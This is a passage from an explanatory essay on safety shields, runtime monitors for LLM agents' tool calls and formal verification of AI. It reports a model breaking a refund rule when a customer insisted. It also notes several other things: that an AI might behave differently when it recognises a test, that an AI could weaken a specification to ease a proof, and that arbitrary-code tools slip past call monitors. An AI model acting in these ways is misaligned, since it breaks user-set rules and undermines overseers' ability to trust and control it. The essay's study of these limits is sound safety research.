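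The agent's tool calls come much closer to meeting the conditions. A tool is a function the agent uses to act on other software, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that assumes a fixed, finite set of tools whose data it can query. One rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions but still tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account when the customer insisted. Agent-C checks each call while the model is generating it and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. It raised rule conformance from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks.

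*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a plan that the agent can fall back on when a call is blocked. Its rules are logical formulas about the record of tool calls. In an airline example, the agent can cancel a reservation only after a call confirms that the customer has not yet flown any part of it. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from a lookup of the reservation, so the model cannot make it up.

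Before the agent acts, the model writes its plan in a small programming language. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the check fails, the model may repair the plan a limited number of times. During the task, a monitor blocks any proposed call that would break a rule when added to the record. The guarantee depends on the monitor because the agent may depart from the plan and some plans never pass the full check. The plan helps the agent find another way to finish the task after the monitor blocks a call.

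He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. No run with SOTERIA broke a rule, while the other methods reached at most 93 percent conformance. The perfect score is expected, since the monitor enforces the same rules that define conformance. The task completion results are more informative. The agents completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best competing method, and the gains ranged from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points.

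The monitor doesn't need a model of the environment because the rule it enforces only requires certain steps to come before others. Blocking a call is always safe under such a rule, since an airline agent that makes no further calls can't wrongly cancel anything. The ball's shield has to look ahead because the ball stops bouncing if nobody hits it, so the shield must sometimes force a hit. Blocking would also not be enough for a rule that requires the agent to do something, such as warn a passenger before a deadline.

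The guarantee also depends on the quality of the rules and the record of calls. In SOTERIA, a language model drafts the rules, and people compare them with the written policy clause by clause. The rules cover only what can be checked against the record of calls, so an agent could give a customer false information in an ordinary message without breaking any of them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) adds that rules about past events need a trustworthy record of where each piece of data came from.

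A tool that runs arbitrary code brings back most of the original difficulty. The monitor can check that the agent got permission before using the tool, but the code may then delete files or contact other servers without making another tool call.

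## Dependence on the model, and the dispute over verified AI

The shield for the small tank with levels 1 to 5 assumes that demand removes 1 or 2 units of water per round. At level 3, it lets the controller leave the pump off, since the level then drops to 1 at worst. If customers draw 3 units in that round, the tank runs dry, even though the program computed the shield correctly and the controller followed it.

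Other features of the real tank have to match the model too. If a clogged pump adds 1 unit instead of 3, a demand of 2 empties the tank from level 1, even while the pump is running. If the gauge reads 3 when the level is 2, the shield permits "off", and a demand of 2 empties the tank. The same demand also empties the tank from level 2 if the pump starts one round late. The safety property also has to capture the harm people care about, because a tank that stays between levels 1 and 5 may still hold contaminated water.

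A designer can guard against some of this by assuming a wider range of disturbances, but this can leave the learner with no choices or make a shield impossible. With demands of 1 to 3, a shield still exists, but it has to require "on" at level 3, so the learner has nothing left to choose. With demands of 1 to 4, the procedure deletes every level, so there is no shield.

### How realistic the models are

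In the 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues argue that requiring a model is realistic, because engineers typically derive such models from first principles and can use probabilities for whatever remains uncertain. This argument works well for the equations of a falling ball, but less well for quantities that no physical law supplies. For the oil pump, they used a consumption pattern that repeats every 20 seconds and added random variation because the exact consumption is unknown. The shield can only protect against as much variation as they included. Assigning probabilities to that variation doesn't change this, because the safety game doesn't use them.

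The oil pump and the voltage converter are industrial cases, but Brorholt and colleagues tested them in simulation, running all of their experiments on a desktop computer. The results therefore don't measure how well either model fits a real machine.

Könighofer and colleagues note that standard shielding also assumes the exact state is observable. When only part of it is, finding the best strategy can become undecidable. A shield can still be cautious and allow fewer actions, but sometimes that leaves none. Suppose the tank's gauge may be off by one level in either direction. A reading of 3 could then mean level 2, where the pump must be on, or level 4, where it must be off. Unless earlier readings rule one of these out, no action is certain to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to prepare a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states in which the shield has no safe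 action.

### When some risk is acceptable

Sensors fail now and then. A model that ignores this overstates safety, but a model that allows sensors to fail at every step could leave no safe action. A probabilistic shield uses a model that includes the probability of such failures, and it blocks an action only if the action would make the risk of a safety violation too high. Designers usually limit this risk over a fixed number of steps, because even a tiny risk per step can make a violation almost certain in the long run.

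Könighofer and colleagues tested such shields on a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind, with risk limits of 0, 3 and 5 percent over 20 steps. With a limit of 0, the drone took a long detour around a building. With a limit of 3 or 5 percent, it flew between the buildings but stayed slightly farther from the walls. It also learned faster and earned more reward than a drone with no shield or with the zero-risk shield.

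However, a limit that the shield checks afresh at every step may not hold for the whole run. In another example from the same article, a controller takes four steps, and the total risk must not exceed 10 percent. At each step, action A is harmless and action B fails with probability 0.1. The shield allows B if the controller could still meet the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. That is true at every step, since the controller could always switch to A from then on. A controller that picks B every time therefore never meets any resistance, and its risk of failure is

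1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, or 34 percent.

Könighofer and colleagues could have designed the shield to track the risks already taken, but they chose not to because such shields tend to be strict and hard to compute.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. Their counterexample works like a coin toss. After either result, the controller can choose a safe action or one that is certain to fail, and the limit on total risk is 50 percent. A strategy that takes the failing action after only one of the two results stays within the limit, but a strategy that takes it after both always fails. After heads, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done after tails, so it must either block a strategy that meets the limit or let through one that doesn't.

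Heck and colleagues therefore aim for a shield that always stays within the limit and can't allow any further strategy without exceeding it. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add recorded choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it. After each addition, they recompute the highest total risk that any allowed strategy could reach, and undo the addition if this exceeds the limit. In the four-step example, the shield could allow B at the second step after A at the first, but not after B, because choosing B at both steps would bring the total risk to 19 percent.

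The shield can also grow while the system is in use, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it might allow the bad action after heads in one run and after tails in another, so the controller would fail every time even though each version of the shield would be safe.

One of their tests used a simulated drone with a risk limit of 20 percent and a controller trained without regard to safety.

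| Shield | Risk of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | 0% | 21% |
| Earlier probabilistic shield | 24% | about 100% |
| Built from recorded runs | 20% | 66% |
| Built during use | 16% | 54% |

With the earlier probabilistic shield, the controller's risk here was 24 percent, the same as with no shield. Both new shields kept the risk within the limit and were far more permissive than the zero-risk shield. But their guarantee holds only if the model's probabilities are correct.

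### Learning the probabilities

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates the probabilities during training. Jensen was not a co-author. The designer lists the possible transitions, and the program counts how often each one occurs. It calculates a range for each probability from these counts, then computes a shield using the least favourable values in each range. It updates the shield every 1,000 training episodes. As data accumulates, the ranges narrow and the shield can become less strict.

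The shield normally allows an action if the controller could still keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5 percent. If no action qualifies, it allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

A strict early shield may block a safe action, and the learner would then never collect the data to show that the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner pick a random action in 5 percent of training steps, even if the shield would block it. Without this exception, the learner missed better routes in two of the five test environments. But the exception also means the shield doesn't guarantee safety during training, which was one of the main reasons to use a pre-shield.

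All five environments were simulations, with between 202 and 2,000 states, and Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall in. Without a shield, the final strategy was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes. The adaptive shield cut this to about 4 percent, roughly the same as a shield computed from the true probabilities. But under the adaptive shield, which was computed without those probabilities, the agent earned a reward of only 8.3, compared with 19.9 under the shield that used them.

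In a second environment, a plane must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. The final strategy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, despite the 5 percent setting. Often no action qualified under the shield, which also doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, the same problem as in the four-step example. In a third environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. It took the safe road when the shield had its usual lookahead of 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps, it took the risky road and was unsafe in 40 percent of episodes.

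More data can correct a wrong probability but can't add a transition that the designer left off the list. An adaptive shield for the tank could learn how often demand is 1 rather than 2, but if the list contains no demand of 3, the shield would still allow "off" at level 3.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI to provide a similar guarantee. This would require a world model that predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier would prove that the AI meets the specification in that model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. A shield already has these parts on a small scale. For the tank, they are the rules for pump and demand, the allowed levels, and the program that deletes unsafe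 levels. As with shielding, nobody would need to understand the AI's inner workings.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in an AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. And powerful AI will change the world, so developers can't assume that conditions will stay as they were in tests. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

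They accept that nobody may be able to build an accurate, understandable model of human behaviour. The world model could instead include a set of things people might do, and the verifier would have to cover all of them. The cruise-control game already treats the car in front this way. But a car's braking is limited, while a person who receives advice from an AI can do almost anything with it. If the set is wide enough to be realistic, there may be no useful action that the verifier can prove safe, just as no shield exists for the tank when demand can reach 4.

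An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies. One is that the guarantee can take the model's own uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a strategy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Under this formula, long runs require a very small ε. The ball's controller makes 1,200 decisions in two minutes, so an ε of 1 in 1,000 guarantees only a 30 percent chance of safety. A 99 percent guarantee would require an ε of about 1 in 120,000. No proof can supply ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the real system. The guarantee therefore still depends on testing.

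They also argue that an AI can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this suggests sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do, while a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes along the way. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that people can't check.

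Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. Anyone can look up the maximum demand in the tank's model and compare it with the water meter's readings. It is much harder to find out what assumptions about demand are implicit in a learned controller.

### Objections from practice

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only errors in the program. It couldn't rule out a short circuit or guarantee a safe landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also draws a different lesson from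 structural engineering than Dalrymple and colleagues do. Engineers' models estimate how likely a bridge or building is to fail, and nobody treats these estimates as guarantees.

Biology is a harder case. To prove that a new virus is harmless, Dickson argues, one would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the starting data would also be hard, since a map of about one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

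A reader's comment on the essay objects that supporters of verification have proposed something much easier, such as proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. This objection seems right, and it brings the task much closer to what shields can do. But the proof would cover only the pathogens on the list, so a machine could meet the specification and still produce a dangerous virus that nobody had thought to include.

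Dickson is also more persuasive against promises of zero risk than against the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows for a limit on the probability of harm. Such a limit could be useful even if it isn't zero, but it would be only as reliable as the model behind it, and nobody has a model of viruses or misinformation that is close to reliable enough.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Hatfield-Dodds is similarly doubtful about biology but broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software. Hatfield-Dodds doesn't see this as a substitute for AI safety work, partly because developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those building generally capable AI.

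### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put some of these ideas into practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers", which would have much the same role as a shield.

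Nora Ammann's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), says the plan changed because AI has advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. ARIA has moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building open-source tools for modelling and verification. The reason given in an interview published by ARIA (2025) was that many of the abilities the specialised systems were meant to provide would probably soon be available anyway.

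ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. Existing projects in this area will run to their scheduled end, but the programme now focuses mainly on cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

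ARIA attributes this change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, and its long-term list of applications still includes power grids and water supply, so the change doesn't prove the critics right. But software is a much easier place to start, because a program's code is already a formal object and the model is therefore less likely to differ from the real thing. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that verification can protect real machines from hackers, but it doesn't prove that the helicopter will fly safely.

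### When proofs become cheap

Dickson predicted that AI would not help much with formal verification until it was too late. That looks too pessimistic about the proofs themselves, since AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major theorems. If an AI could also prove that the transition relation used to build a shield is complete, and a small, trusted program could check the proof, designers might no longer have to choose between fast sampling and a guarantee.

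None of this would help with an unexpected demand for water, which could empty the tank without making the proof incorrect. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people will need to check these carefully. Checking is especially important if an AI writes both the model and the proof, because it could make the theorem easier to prove by leaving out an awkward disturbance.

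Ammann's programme also plans to monitor systems in use to check whether what happens is consistent with the model. For the tank, a monitor would raise an alarm the first time demand reached 3. If the tank was at level 5, the water would drop to 2, and the designer could compute a new shield before any harm was done. But if the tank was at level 3 with the pump off, it would already be empty when the alarm sounded.
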